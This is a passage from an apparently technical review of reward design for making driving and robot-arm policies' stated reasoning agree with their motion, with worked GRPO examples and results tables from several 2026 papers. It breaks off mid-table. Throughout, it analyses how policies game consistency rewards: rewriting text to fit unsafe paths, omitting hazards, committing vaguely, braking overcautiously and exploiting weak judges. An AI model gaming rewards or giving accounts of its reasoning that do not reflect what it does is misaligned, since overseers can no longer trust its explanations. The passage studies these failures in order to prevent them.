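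The negative advantages apply to the whole output, so they also make driving on after the word "yield" less likely, but this effect can be tiny. Suppose the policy writes "yield" half the time and then drives on in 98% of those cases. In a simple model where each choice has its own score, the standard policy gradient summed over the four outputs is −1.00 for writing "yield" and −0.02 for driving on after it. The words therefore change fifty times as fast as the motion, because a choice that the policy makes almost every time barely responds to training.

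*Alpamayo-R1* uses a variant that turns the advantages into positive weights, exp(βA_i) divided by its sum over the group. With β = 1, each "proceed" output in the first group gets a weight of 0.37 and each "yield" output gets 0.13. Equal weights of 0.25 would leave the policy unchanged on average, so this variant still makes "proceed" more likely and "yield" less likely.

The second group has a mean of 0.75. Braking after "yield" now has an advantage of +0.25 and driving on after "yield" has −0.75, so the policy learns to brake when it has written "yield". But the advantages of the two "yield" texts add up to −0.5, while those of the two "proceed" texts add up to +0.5, so the policy also learns to write "yield" less and less often. If both "yield" outputs had braked, all four rewards would have been 1 and every advantage zero, even though half of the trajectories drive at a pedestrian.

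A second reward, w, for writing the correct decision (here "yield") can reverse this. In the first group, "yield" gains probability only if w is greater than 1, the full reward for a match. In the second group, w only needs to be greater than 0.5, so this reward can be smaller once the motion sometimes follows the text.

A penalty for driving at the pedestrian has no effect in the first group, because all four outputs receive it and subtracting the mean removes it. In the second group, a penalty of 1 changes the advantages to +1, −1, 0 and 0. Training then strongly reinforces braking after "yield" and no longer makes the word itself less likely. The policy still has to brake at least once in a group for the penalty to have any effect.

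### Separate credit for text and path

The text changes to fit the trajectory in this example because every token in an output shares one advantage. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that first states a meta-action and then writes its waypoints, but it applies different rewards to the two parts. The reward for matching the human driver's meta-action updates only the tokens that state the meta-action, while the rewards for a good path and for consistency update only the trajectory tokens.

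If the human driver yielded, both "yield" texts in the first group would now gain probability. The consistency reward would make driving on after "yield" less likely, without directly penalising the word. This protection is only partial, because the text and path come from the same network and an update aimed at one can also change the other. The policy would also need to produce a braking path before training could reward one.

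Zheng and colleagues compared the rewards on difficult scenes from Waymo's driving data. The driving score in this table is Waymo's, which is based on expert ratings of possible paths.

| Training | Stated action matches path | Driving score | ADE over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 91.31% | 7.893 | 2.774 m |
| Trajectory reward | 88.50% | 8.009 | 2.627 m |
| Trajectory and consistency rewards | 98.80% | 8.052 | 2.674 m |
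| All three rewards, separate credit | 98.79% | 8.060 | 2.616 m |
| All three rewards, shared credit | 95.95% | 7.978 | 2.660 m |

The trajectory reward improved the driving but lowered the match between the stated decision and the trajectory. NVIDIA's reasoning reward also lowered the match while improving the text, so improving either the text or the path alone can make them agree less. Adding the consistency reward removed almost all of the mismatch, but again this helped the driving only a little. The driving score rose by just 0.043, and the trajectory error increased slightly.

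In one of their examples, a car has been standing still and the light is green. After supervised training, the policy states that it will accelerate but outputs a path that hardly moves, apparently because the car had not been moving. After reinforcement learning with this reward, the policy outputs a path that accelerates, as stated.

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to drive through roadworks. The policy writes a reason, names one of five steering actions, and gives 15 waypoints as positions in the camera image. Apart from a check on the output's format, the only reward is for a match between the named action and the waypoints. The software averages the curvature of the path, converts the average into one of the five actions, and compares it with the named one. An exact match earns 1, the right direction with the wrong sharpness earns 0.5, and anything else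 earns 0. The training also leaves out the usual penalty for drifting away from the supervised model.

Agreement rose from 80.2% to 100%. Mean path error fell from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels, and the share of paths that hit an obstacle fell from 11.49% to 7.03%. Training on a pure match reward coincided with safer paths here, unlike in NVIDIA's ablation. The policy's initial level of agreement probably matters. A policy that already steers as stated in four cases out of five resembles a third group in the example above, where most "yield" outputs brake and the reward mainly corrects the exceptions.

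However, the size of the safety gain depends on which labels the policy learned from. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from a weaker model, the collision rate fell by only about one percentage point, from 8.39% to 7.43%. In most mismatches before reinforcement learning, the policy announced that it would steer but produced a straight path. The lower errors suggest that training fixed at least some of these by making the path curve rather than changing the stated decision.

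### Checking the reasons as well as the decision

The rewards so far compare a stated decision with a path, so a policy can write "the road is empty, so I will stop", then stop, and receive the full reward. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the check to the reasons. In complex scenes, its policy fills in fields for the driving conditions, the critical objects, the available lanes and the planned action, then adds a brief explanation. The policy's output ends with a meta-action and includes no trajectory.

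A program then applies nine rules to the fields. If the policy lists an immediate obstacle in its path, the final action must be to slow down or stop. If it lists a red light for its lane, the action must be to stop. The policy must not change lanes towards a blocked lane, or accelerate after marking an object, a lane or the visibility as uncertain. One rule detects phantom braking, where the policy slows or stops despite listing no signal or critical object and marking its lane as free. Another compares any verbs of intention in the explanation with the final action. If the output breaks any rule, the whole output fails.

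Two annotators judged the consistency of 585 written outputs, ignoring whether the facts were right. The program agreed with them on 563, or 96.2%. The outputs came from three methods of producing training labels, so the figure does not measure agreement on text from a policy trained to satisfy the program.

The labels in the final dataset passed all the consistency rules in 98.5% of audited scenes, but a policy trained to imitate them passed in only 62.15%. Yang and colleagues then compared several training methods.

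| Training | Passes all rules | Correct speed and steering action |
|---|---|---|
| None for driving (Qwen3-VL as released) | 72.20% | 17.77% |
| Supervised only | 62.15% | 70.73% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 85.75% | 42.51% |
| Supervised, then rewards from a language-model judge | 90.65% | 77.18% |
| Supervised, then rewards from the rules | 97.20% | 80.14% |

In the first three rows, higher consistency does not always come with better planning. The released model is more consistent than the supervised one but chooses the right action about a quarter as often. Reinforcement learning without supervised training makes the policy more consistent still, but most of its decisions are wrong. Only supervised training followed by reinforcement learning gives high scores on both.

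A policy could satisfy most of these rules by leaving the obstacle out of its list of critical objects. Yang and colleagues guard against this by also rewarding correct scene descriptions. When they added the logic reward, which includes this component, to a basic reward for format and correct actions, the share of outputs passing all the rules rose from 71.50% to 96.96%. The accuracy of the scene descriptions also rose, from 77.68% to 90.34%, so the policy was not passing by leaving out obstacles.

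The match between stated decision and trajectory carried over only in part to unusual scenes from other sources. Across six sets of these scenes, the average pass rate was 85.18%, and it was lowest in rain or snow and in scenes that depended on reading traffic signs. Description and planning were also worst in those two sets, where a supervisor would have most wanted to rely on the text.

*Bridging Physical Reasoning and Task Generalization via Visual Action Outcome Reasoning Alignment* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) compares a model's stated reasoning with what happens after it acts. The method, VAORA, trains a vision-language model on physics puzzles. A grounding reward compares the reasoning with the scene before the model acts. Two more rewards compare what the model wrote about collisions and about placement with the visible result. To make these comparisons, VAORA translates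 both the text and the observations into a shared set of symbols.

The collision and placement rewards depend on the quality of the action:

r = r_DQN · (1 + R_collision + R_placement)

where r_DQN is an estimate, from a separately trained expert agent, of the probability that the action will solve the puzzle. Suppose each of the two match rewards can be 0 or 1. An action with an 80% chance of success earns 2.4 if the text predicted its results correctly and 0.8 if it did not. An action with a 10% chance earns at most 0.3. Describing a bad action accurately therefore pays less than describing a good one badly. If a driving reward worked the same way, "proceed" followed by a path towards the pedestrian would earn close to nothing, and the first GRPO group would no longer favour it.

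Ko and colleagues report better results on unseen puzzles and in an unfamiliar environment. A car can't cause a collision just to check whether its text predicted one, so using this kind of reward for driving would require a simulator or a model that forecasts the consequences.

Making a match reward depend on quality does not always help. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026) studies a reward for giving the same answer to a clean video and a disturbed copy. If the answer to the clean video is wrong, rewarding agreement can reinforce the mistake, which the paper calls being "consistently wrong". However, a variant that adjusted the reward based on whether the clean answer was correct did worse than the unadjusted reward. The paper's explanation is that a stable reward mattered more than a finely tuned one.

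### How text can earn the reward cheaply

A match is only as precise as the action labels it uses. Zheng and colleagues count a left turn and a left lane change both as "left", to avoid penalising distinctions that a path alone can't settle. Their rules count a path as decelerating if its speed falls by about 0.45 metres per second every second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second could slow at that rate for five seconds, cover 44 metres and still be moving at 7.75 metres per second. Its path would match a stated decision to "decelerate" even if there were a pedestrian 20 metres ahead.

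Jiang and colleagues measure a car's direction by its average curvature, and this can hide a manoeuvre. A car that swings left around a barrier and then right again, as is common in roadworks, has an average curvature near zero, so it counts as going straight. Their reward also ignores speed, so it doesn't check whether the car follows a stated decision to stop for a worker.

Finer vocabularies close some of these gaps. In *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), each meta-action has a start and end time within a 6.4-second window, such as keeping speed for 0.9 seconds and then accelerating, so a check could catch a car that brakes too late. But precise statements are harder to get right. When Zheng and colleagues cut the interval for speed actions from five seconds to one, the number of different patterns in their training data rose from 4 to 221. Finer labels improved the path when the researchers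 supplied the correct ones, but not when the policy had to predict them.

With any vocabulary, this reward favors the label that the policy's motion fits most reliably, because the expected reward equals the chance that the motion will fit the label. On an ordinary road, that label is often "keep speed and keep the lane". If the parser treats a stop as a kind of slowing, "slow down" is more likely to match than "stop before the line".

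The parser's treatment of vague text matters just as much. *Alpamayo-R1* gives such text a reward of 0, so a clear commitment that the trajectory matches half the time earns more than an evasion. Yang and colleagues' rule for verbs of intention applies only to explanations that contain such a verb, so a policy trained on that rule alone could score perfectly by never stating an intention. The other eight rules and the reward for an accurate scene description discourage this, but they do not require the explanation to commit to anything.

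Partial credit helps when no output in a group fully matches its stated decision. Suppose all four outputs announce a sharp left turn, but two paths bend slightly left and two go straight. A strict reward gives every output 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The graded reward of Jiang and colleagues gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which favours the paths that turn left. However, the policy can stop distinguishing between gentle and sharp turns. On each side, their thresholds put 20% of training paths in the ordinary "steer" range and 5% in the "sharp" range. On similar paths, a policy that wrote "steer left" for every leftward path would receive 1 in four cases out of five and 0.5 in the fifth, an average of 0.9.

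The reward weights determine which of these shortcuts raises the total reward. If the consistency reward has too little weight, the text and path can diverge, as both NVIDIA and Zheng and colleagues found when they left it out. Too much weight can improve consistency but make the driving worse. When Yang and colleagues raised the weight of either the logic reward or their separate reward for caution above its default, consistency hardly improved and planning accuracy fell slightly. They suspect that the policy had become too cautious. The rules mostly penalize accelerating and failing to brake, so a policy can avoid penalties by describing many hazards and then choosing "decelerate".

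*Commit2Drive* (2026) counts the rewards of Alpamayo-R1 and DriveMA among methods that encourage consistency without guaranteeing it. *GRAVA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) guarantees consistency between the driving command and the path. Its policy writes grounded reasoning and then an exact command, which a fixed geometric formula converts into the path. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards only the quality of the driving. The reasoning can still contradict the command, however. For example, the policy could write that it will wait for the pedestrian and then issue the command to drive on.

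## Rewarding every step with a learned critic

A policy that steers left and cites a parked van that isn't there still earns the full reward for matching its decision to its path. To detect this kind of error as well, Foutter and colleagues built a critic, Pinocchio, that evaluates each step from the camera image to the trajectory, and they used its evaluations as a reward in reinforcement learning.

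Released models often describe the scene incorrectly. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) examined 300 outputs of Alpamayo-R1 from 100 driving scenes. The model's text matched the scene 42.5% of the time and missed pedestrians in a third of the scenes where they were relevant. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised training, and its successor Alpamayo-1.5 adds reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded agreement between reasoning and action, but *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the newer model's text still contains errors.

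### Better paths without better text

Foutter and colleagues first asked whether reinforcement learning had improved Alpamayo's text along with its driving. They ran the checkpoints from before and after that stage on the same 200 samples. An annotator compared both texts with the camera image and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which checkpoint had the lower trajectory error, sideways and along the road.

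The sideways error fell most reliably when the annotator preferred the newer text, but it also fell when both texts were equally wrong about the scene and when the older text was better. When the two texts were of similar quality, the newer checkpoint reduced the error along the road by similar amounts whether or not the text fitted the scene. The older checkpoint did better in only one category, where the text had changed from one wrong account to another.

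Foutter and colleagues call the link between gains in the text and gains in the trajectory inconclusive, which seems right. If both checkpoints produce "yield to the pedestrian" and the newer one brakes more smoothly, the trajectory has improved without any change in the text, but the policy may still have used the text to decide. Cases where the text got worse and the trajectory got better are harder to explain if the policy uses its text. However, there was one annotator, and with 200 samples split into six categories, some categories are small.

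### Teaching a critic to find contradictions

Pinocchio judges the five pairs introduced earlier. To learn what a contradiction looks like, it needed examples of good and bad reasoning. Foutter and colleagues assembled 40,000 records, 10,000 from each of four sources:

- reasoning that Gemini had written for recorded human drives, which is mostly sound
- outputs of the driving policy after supervised fine-tuning, with whatever mistakes it made
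- records in which a program had replaced one part, such as the justification or the waypoints, with the same part from another drive
- records in which Gemini had rewritten one part to create a single contradiction

The last group is meant to be difficult. Gemini had to avoid contradictions that a keyword search could find, and to consider near misses as well as dramatic changes. For example, it might change a crossing vehicle in the scene description to a parked one, so that the description no longer supports the decision to yield.

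Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every pair in every record as consistent or inconsistent. It received the text, the waypoints, the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed. Its instructions for the second pair were to compare the justification with the image and ignore the scene description. This undermines the edit just described, because if the image shows a crossing vehicle, the unedited justification still fits it. The second pair then passes, and the altered description fails the first pair instead. The labels therefore do little to teach the critic to judge whether a justification follows from the policy's own description.

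Four people labelled 100 of the records to check Gemini's labels. The table gives Gemini's raw agreement with the human majority, leaving out ties, and Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The last column gives the finished critic's balanced accuracy against Gemini's labels on 250 held-out annotations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent pairs and the accuracy on inconsistent pairs.

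| Pair, as Gemini judged it | Gemini agrees with human majority | Mean κ, Gemini and each person | Mean κ between people | Critic's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 87% | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.81 |
| Image and justification | 87% | 0.385 | 0.526 | 0.78 |
| Justification and meta-action | 95% | 0.720 | 0.685 | 0.94 |
| Meta-action and trajectory | 88% | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.88 |
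| Justification and trajectory | 88% | 0.628 | 0.587 | 0.90 |

The raw percentages overstate Gemini's agreement with the majority on the second pair, because two raters with the same labeling habits would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Gemini's κ, which corrects for chance, was 0.523. Foutter and colleagues defend the label by noting that this is almost the same as the 0.526 between individual people. But a majority vote is steadier than one person's opinion, so a typical annotator would probably also have scored higher against the majority than against another individual.

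Gemini appears to match the human annotators on the first pair partly because one of the four was an outlier. That annotator's κ with the others was 0.26 or 0.27, while the other three had κ values of 0.64 to 0.73 with one another and 0.55 to 0.59 with Gemini. So on both pairs that depend on reading the image, Gemini is somewhat less reliable than the annotators who agreed with one another.

The critic is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to output a one-word verdict on one pair at a time. Its overall balanced accuracy is 0.87, and it is weakest on the same two pairs. This accuracy is measured against Gemini's labels, so the critic's errors add to Gemini's.

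### The reward

Foutter and colleagues start from a constrained problem, in which the policy should minimise trajectory error while each pair matches at least a set share of the time. They turn the constraints into reward terms:

r = −ADE + Σ log P_k + r_format, summed over the five pairs k

P_k is the critic's probability that pair k is consistent. The format term is +1 for a well-formed output and −10 otherwise. The three terms have equal weight, so reducing the average error by a metre increases the reward as much as raising one P_k from 0.33 to 0.90.

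A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so one low-scoring pair can sharply lower the total. Five pairs at 0.9 give about −0.5, and lowering one of them to 0.01 gives about −5.0. The scores are also graded rather than pass/fail, so GRPO can usually rank the outputs in a group even when none of them passes every check. But the policy receives only one number per output. If an output mentions a van that isn't there, the reward drops as much for the waypoint tokens as for the sentence that mentions the van.

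Checking the image should make it harder for the policy to change its text to fit a bad path. In an invented example, a pedestrian is on a crossing and three outputs all have the car drive on. The critic gives 0.9 to a pair of text and path that passes the check and 0.1 to one that fails.

| Text | Pairs that fail | Σ log P_k |
|---|---|---|
| "A pedestrian is crossing, so I will yield" | The two that involve the trajectory | −4.9 |
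| "The crossing is empty, so I will keep my speed" | The two that involve the image | −4.9 |
| "The road is straight and well marked, so I will keep my speed" | None | −0.5 |

Under a pure match reward, the second text would score higher than the first. Here they tie, which is an improvement. But the third text scores much higher than both because it makes no false claim. Gemini is instructed to check whether the things the text mentions are in the image, but not whether the text leaves out something important. A critic trained on those labels is therefore unlikely to penalise a text for omitting the pedestrian.

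The trajectory term can't distinguish between these three outputs because they follow the same path. It helps only if another output in the group brakes, as the human driver did. That output would have a low trajectory error, and if its text also named the pedestrian, it would earn the highest reward.

### Results on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained the policy on about 100,000 US driving scenes, with 16 outputs per scene and the critic held fixed. They compared it with policies trained from the same supervised checkpoint on other rewards. One reward was the trajectory error alone. Another came from a judge that graded the policy's output against the expert's from 0 to 5, using the grading instructions from *Alpamayo-R1*. This judge was the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the critic, but without fine-tuning.

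The main test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini judged the consistency of the outputs, and all figures except the error are percentages.

| | Supervised only | Trajectory error | Judge with expert text | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 6.117 m | 4.169 m | 4.282 m | 4.324 m |
| All five pairs consistent | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| Image and scene description | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
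| Image and justification | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Justification and meta-action | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Meta-action and trajectory | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Justification and trajectory | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |

Rewarding only the trajectory raised overall consistency by almost 16 points, even though the reward did not depend on the text. The supervised policy's paths were poor, and a poor path often fails to carry out a sensible plan, so better driving closed part of the gap between plan and path. In DriveMA, the same kind of reward slightly lowered the match between stated and actual driving, but that policy already drove as stated in 91% of cases.

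Pinocchio's policy has the highest overall score, but its trajectory error is about 4% higher than that of the policy trained on error alone. Its advantage over the judge is 3.9 points on German scenes and 2.4 points on American scenes (64.8% against 62.4%). Those margins are too large to be due to chance in which scenes were tested. But Gemini graded only the first of three trials, so the results don't show how much the consistency scores vary between trials.

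The judge did better on all three pairs that leave out the trajectory, and clearly so on the scene description. Foutter and colleagues attribute its lead on the two pairs that involve the image to the critic's weakness there. The judge also had the advantage of a reference description of the scene, while Pinocchio had to work from the image. The judge's policy may be better for telling a person whether there is a pedestrian ahead, but Pinocchio's policy is better at doing what it says.

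None of the baselines rewards only a match between text and motion, as NVIDIA's rules do, so we can't tell from the experiment whether all five pairs are needed or whether checking the last two would have produced most of the gain. The results also don't include a measure of how specific the justifications were. Gemini passes a justification that makes no definite claim about the motion, so the 12-point rise over the trajectory-only policy in the last row could come partly from vaguer text. The rise in the row above is better evidence because a meta-action must come from a fixed list.

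The failures also overlap. With Pinocchio, 38.6% of outputs failed at least one check. The scene description failed in 30.8% and the match between justification and trajectory in 28.9%, so both failed in at least 21% of outputs. One possible cause is that the policy describes a hazard that isn't there and says it will brake, but then drives on because its cameras show a clear road. The text would then be unfaithful even though the driving was good. Another is that Gemini, which gives all its verdicts on an output at once, becomes stricter after finding one mistake.

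### Rewarding the influence of the text

Two other baselines tried to reward the text's influence directly. The first, ADE-Reason, pays the policy when its reasoning makes its own trajectory more probable:

r = tanh(10 · [log p(a | o, z) − log p(a | o)])

The second, ADE-Swap, compares how probable the trajectory is after the policy's own reasoning with how probable it is after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. ADE-Reason lowered overall consistency to 25.0%, below the supervised policy's score. ADE-Swap reached 43.9%, about the same as the trajectory reward alone.

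The formula may partly explain the first result. The bracketed term sums log-probabilities over a whole trajectory, and a difference of just 0.3 already gives a reward of 0.995. Once the text helps at all, nearly every output gets the maximum reward, so the rewards GRPO compares barely differ.

The starting policy may also have made little use of its text. Wang's course report *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, by one of Pinocchio's authors, tested a related supervised checkpoint on 336 scenes. The mean error was 6.840 metres with reasoning text and 6.841 without it. The reasoning made up about 5% of the tokens available to the model, and mostly picked a manoeuvre without discussing distances. The comparison is rough because, as Wang notes, the two conditions used different prompts and the model was unfamiliar with the one without reasoning. Rewarding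 the text for lowering the error then worked no better than rewarding a low error directly (6.10 metres against 6.08), although the training was too short to change the policy much.

### Hazards painted into the scene

Foutter and colleagues tested how the policies handle rare dangers by having Gemini edit the camera image in each of 66 German scenes. Each edit added one hazard, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each policy's output on the original and edited images. It gave separate scores from 0 to 2 for the reasoning, for the path, and for whether the two fitted each other and the hazard. Only a 2 counted as a success. A path scored 2 if it clearly braked or steered away, even if another manoeuvre would have been better.

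The paper reports percentages. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit them, and Alpamayo-1.5's percentages fit 65 scenes.

| | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Joint correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 18.2% (12) | 31.8% (21) | 7.6% (5) |
| Judge with expert text | 9.1% (6) | 21.2% (14) | 4.5% (3) |
| Trajectory error | 16.7% (11) | 24.2% (16) | 4.5% (3) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% (11) | 15.4% (10) | 4.6% (3) |

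The paper's headline result is that Pinocchio's policy is 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo-1.5. This ratio comes from the last column, which shows five scenes for Pinocchio and three for Alpamayo-1.5. Eight tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 73% of the time, so the result is no real evidence that one policy is better. Judging a single scene differently could change the ratio to 1.3 or 2.

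Pinocchio's path responded in 21 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5's in 10, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. But the two models differ in much more than the critic. Manalu and colleagues note that Alpamayo-1.5 uses four camera views, while the edit changed only the forward image, so some of its input may still have shown the road without the hazard. Pinocchio leads the policy trained on trajectory error, which shares its starting point, by five scenes.

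The low joint scores matter more than the ranking. Pinocchio's policy responded properly with its path in 21 scenes and with its text in 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted to a hazard that its text did not properly identify. If proper text and path responses had occurred independently, about four scenes would have had both, and five did. Gemini scored the joint response separately, so this comparison is only approximate, but it gives little sign that identifying the hazard in the text led to the manoeuvre.

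Foutter and colleagues describe the test as a directional signal under extreme conditions, since none of the models had trained on AI-generated images. They also say the low scores show how much reasoning policies still need to improve in rare situations.

### One model as teacher and examiner

Gemini wrote the reasoning that the policy first learned from. It also wrote or rewrote the text in at least half of the critic's training records, labelled all of those records, and graded the final results. It both made and graded the hazard scenes. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a judge gives inflated scores because it is related to the model that wrote the training data. Both leading policies in the German test are exposed to this problem, because Pinocchio's critic learned Gemini's verdicts and the other judge used "expert" text that Gemini wrote.

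Using Gemini to grade a policy trained with a smaller critic catches some kinds of cheating. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to satisfy one judge and checked the results with three stronger judges from different companies. On medical questions, the share of newly rewarded points that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that small judges that don't reason before scoring were especially easy to exploit. Policies trained with them earned high rewards while their scores from an independent judge fell very low.

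Pinocchio is also a small judge that outputs a verdict without reasoning, but the policy trained with it showed no similar collapse when Gemini graded it. The policy therefore probably didn't get its score by exploiting mistakes that only the critic makes. Gemini's grading can't rule out that the policy exploited mistakes the critic inherited from Gemini. If Gemini accepts a description that leaves out the pedestrian, the critic learns to accept it, the policy can learn to write it, and Gemini accepts it again in the final test.

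A shared judge doesn't always inflate a result. When *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) had a model from another company re-score its outputs, the improvement was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. The same check would be fairly easy to run for Pinocchio. The existing human check can't replace it, because it covered 100 records from the critic's training data, which were collected before any policy had learned to score well with the critic.

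Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the critic inherits Gemini's errors and that the second pair is hard to label. They also state that a policy can pass every check while computing its motion without using the text, which their proof allows. They call the score "faithfulness", but it measures consistency and grounding. None of their tests edits the text to see whether the path changes accordingly.

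Their third stated limit is that all the tests are open-loop, meaning that the policy predicts a path for a recorded scene and the prediction doesn't affect what happens next. In closed-loop driving, a car that brakes too little is closer to the pedestrian at the next step and has to write its reasoning and plan again from there. Open-loop gains may shrink there. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, a controller that adjusts how strongly the text guides Alpamayo-1.5's path cut the open-loop error cost by 16.5%, but in closed-loop simulation it raised the number of scenes passed only from 252 to 262 out of 300.

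## Changing only the motion to fit the text

Most of the rewards described so far update one network that produces both text and motion, so a policy can increase its reward by changing its text. CoRAct, Zhang and colleagues' method for robot arms, prevents this by training only the starting noise of the action expert. The probability of each text, p(z | o), stays the same, and only p(a | z, o) changes. In the earlier example, a driving policy that wrote "brake" in 90 of the 100 hazard scenes would still write it in about 90 after this training.

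### A reasoning text made of numbers

CoRAct's reasoning text is mostly numeric. It gives how far and in which direction the gripper should move, how it should rotate, and whether it should be open or closed. It also gives a waypoint, the pixel where the gripper should appear in the camera image after the movement. Software calculates these labels from the demonstrations by comparing the gripper's pose before and after a movement and projecting its later position into the image. Each label summarises the demonstrated motion, so labelling doesn't require guessing what the demonstrator was thinking.

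One part of the policy takes the images and the instruction and writes the text. An action expert then turns noise into a chunk of eight steps with seven values each. A third part uses the current observation and the action to predict the image the camera will show after the movement. It doesn't receive the text, because if it had access to the waypoint written there, it might learn to draw the gripper at that point regardless of where the arm went.

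Zhang and colleagues train all of these parts on demonstrations and then freeze them.

### Training the starting noise

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts a robot through the starting noise, without retraining its action generator. It treats the frozen generator as part of the environment and trains a small policy to choose the noise. CoRAct's version reads the frozen model's internal representation h of the observation and the text, then outputs a mean and a spread for the noise:

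ε ~ N(μ(h), σ²(h))

For each observation, training draws eight noise samples, and the frozen expert turns each one into a candidate motion a_i. The reward is

R_i = −Σ λ_k · ‖M_k(a_i) − m_k‖ / τ_k + λ_vis · exp(−d_i / τ_u)

The sum covers translation, rotation and the gripper. For each, m_k is the movement in the text, M_k(a_i) is the movement the candidate makes, τ_k puts the units on a common scale, and λ_k is a weight. In the last term, d_i is the distance in pixels between the waypoint in the text and the gripper, which a detector finds in the predicted image. τ_u sets how quickly this part of the reward falls with distance.

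Suppose that, according to the text, the arm should move 4 cm to the right and close the gripper. This invented example has four candidates instead of eight. All weights are 1, and the scales are 1 cm for position and 5 pixels for the waypoint. A wrong gripper state counts as an error of 1, and the rotation is always correct.

| Position error | Gripper | Waypoint error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
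| 0.1 cm | Closes | 1 px | 0.72 | +0.85 |
| 0.4 cm | Closes | 5 px | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| 0.2 cm | Stays open | 2 px | −0.53 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 cm | Closes | 10 px | −0.66 | −0.54 |

GRPO makes noise similar to the noise that produced the top two candidates more likely, and noise similar to the noise that produced the bottom two less likely. All four candidates have the same text, so GRPO can't reward or penalize the wording.

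The text in this training stage comes from the demonstrations, not from the policy. Zhang and colleagues use 5% of the data, held out from the frozen model's training, because the model's errors on familiar examples would be unrealistically small. When the robot runs, the policy writes its own text, draws one noise sample and executes the result, without having to generate and compare several candidates.

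### A closer match and a smaller gain in success

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the motion matched the text with each reward and with both.

| Rewards used | Position error | Rotation error | Gripper agreement | Waypoint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 cm | 0.534° | 69.8% | 5.998 px |
| Movement | 0.209 cm | 0.478° | 87.7% | 2.904 px |
| Waypoint | 0.232 cm | 0.494° | 85.2% | 2.706 px |
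| Both | 0.171 cm | 0.420° | 91.8% | 0.542 px |

These are large improvements, but the measures are nearly the same as the rewards. The waypoint error of 0.542 pixels also comes from the predicted image, so it is based on the gripper's predicted final position. The predictor learned only from demonstrated motions and may be less accurate for unusual ones.

The row for the waypoint reward is more informative, because gripper agreement rose by 15 points even though that reward doesn't score the gripper's state directly. Perhaps the motion began to follow the text more generally. Either reward may also train the noise policy to avoid unusual starting points, which would make the arm less erratic regardless of the text.

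Task success rose much less. The table shows results on two simulated benchmarks. VLABench requires more common sense and language understanding, while RoboCasa tests everyday manipulation skills.

| | VLABench | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning text | 39.2% | 68.6% |
| Movement text | 44.3% | 72.9% |
| Movement and waypoint text | 47.5% | 73.5% |
| Both texts, movement reward | 49.3% | 74.6% |
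| Both texts, both rewards | 51.8% | 75.5% |

On VLABench, adding the text raised success by 8.3 points, and aligning the motion with it added another 4.3. On RoboCasa the gains were 4.9 and 2.0 points. With 50 trials on each of ten VLABench tasks, a gap of 4.3 points would arise by chance roughly one time in six if the trials were independent. Success rose with alignment on both benchmarks, which makes the gains more credible, but the effect is still uncertain.

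The full method had or tied for the highest success rate in nine of ten comparisons with other policies, including tests with unfamiliar objects, lighting and scenes. The exception was unfamiliar textures in VLABench, where π0 succeeded in 32.2% of trials and CoRAct in 30.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 trials of each of three tasks on a real robot. The percentages correspond to these counts.

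| | CoRAct | π0.5 | LaST0, which reasons without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing an apple off a plate and putting juice there | 17 | 10 | 12 |
| Spelling a word from a picture with letter blocks | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Picking three named fruits | 19 | 17 | 15 |

CoRAct succeeded in 50 of 90 trials, compared with 37 for the better of the other two. However, the comparison doesn't include CoRAct without alignment, so the improvement could come from the reasoning format or the model itself. Writing the reasoning word by word would have been too slow on the real robot, so separate parts of the network instead predicted the joint movements and the waypoint, and fixed rules turned those numbers into text.

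### Following the text or copying the demonstrator

A noise policy can earn the reward without using the text, because the training text summarises the demonstrated motion. The policy also receives information about the camera images, and it could learn from the images alone to produce the demonstrator's motion, which matches the text. As with Car A and Car B, a policy that follows its text and one that ignores it can earn the same reward. Separating them would require training examples in which the text specifies a motion other than the usual one.

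One of the paper's experiments comes close to testing this. The policy learned only from expert demonstrations, so it often wrote poor instructions for itself after a mistake. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol revise these instructions while the robot was running, using only the movement part of the text. The table shows success on two VLABench tasks.

| | Inserting a flower | Handling a chemistry tube |
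|---|---|---|
| Neither alignment nor correction | 24% | 22% |
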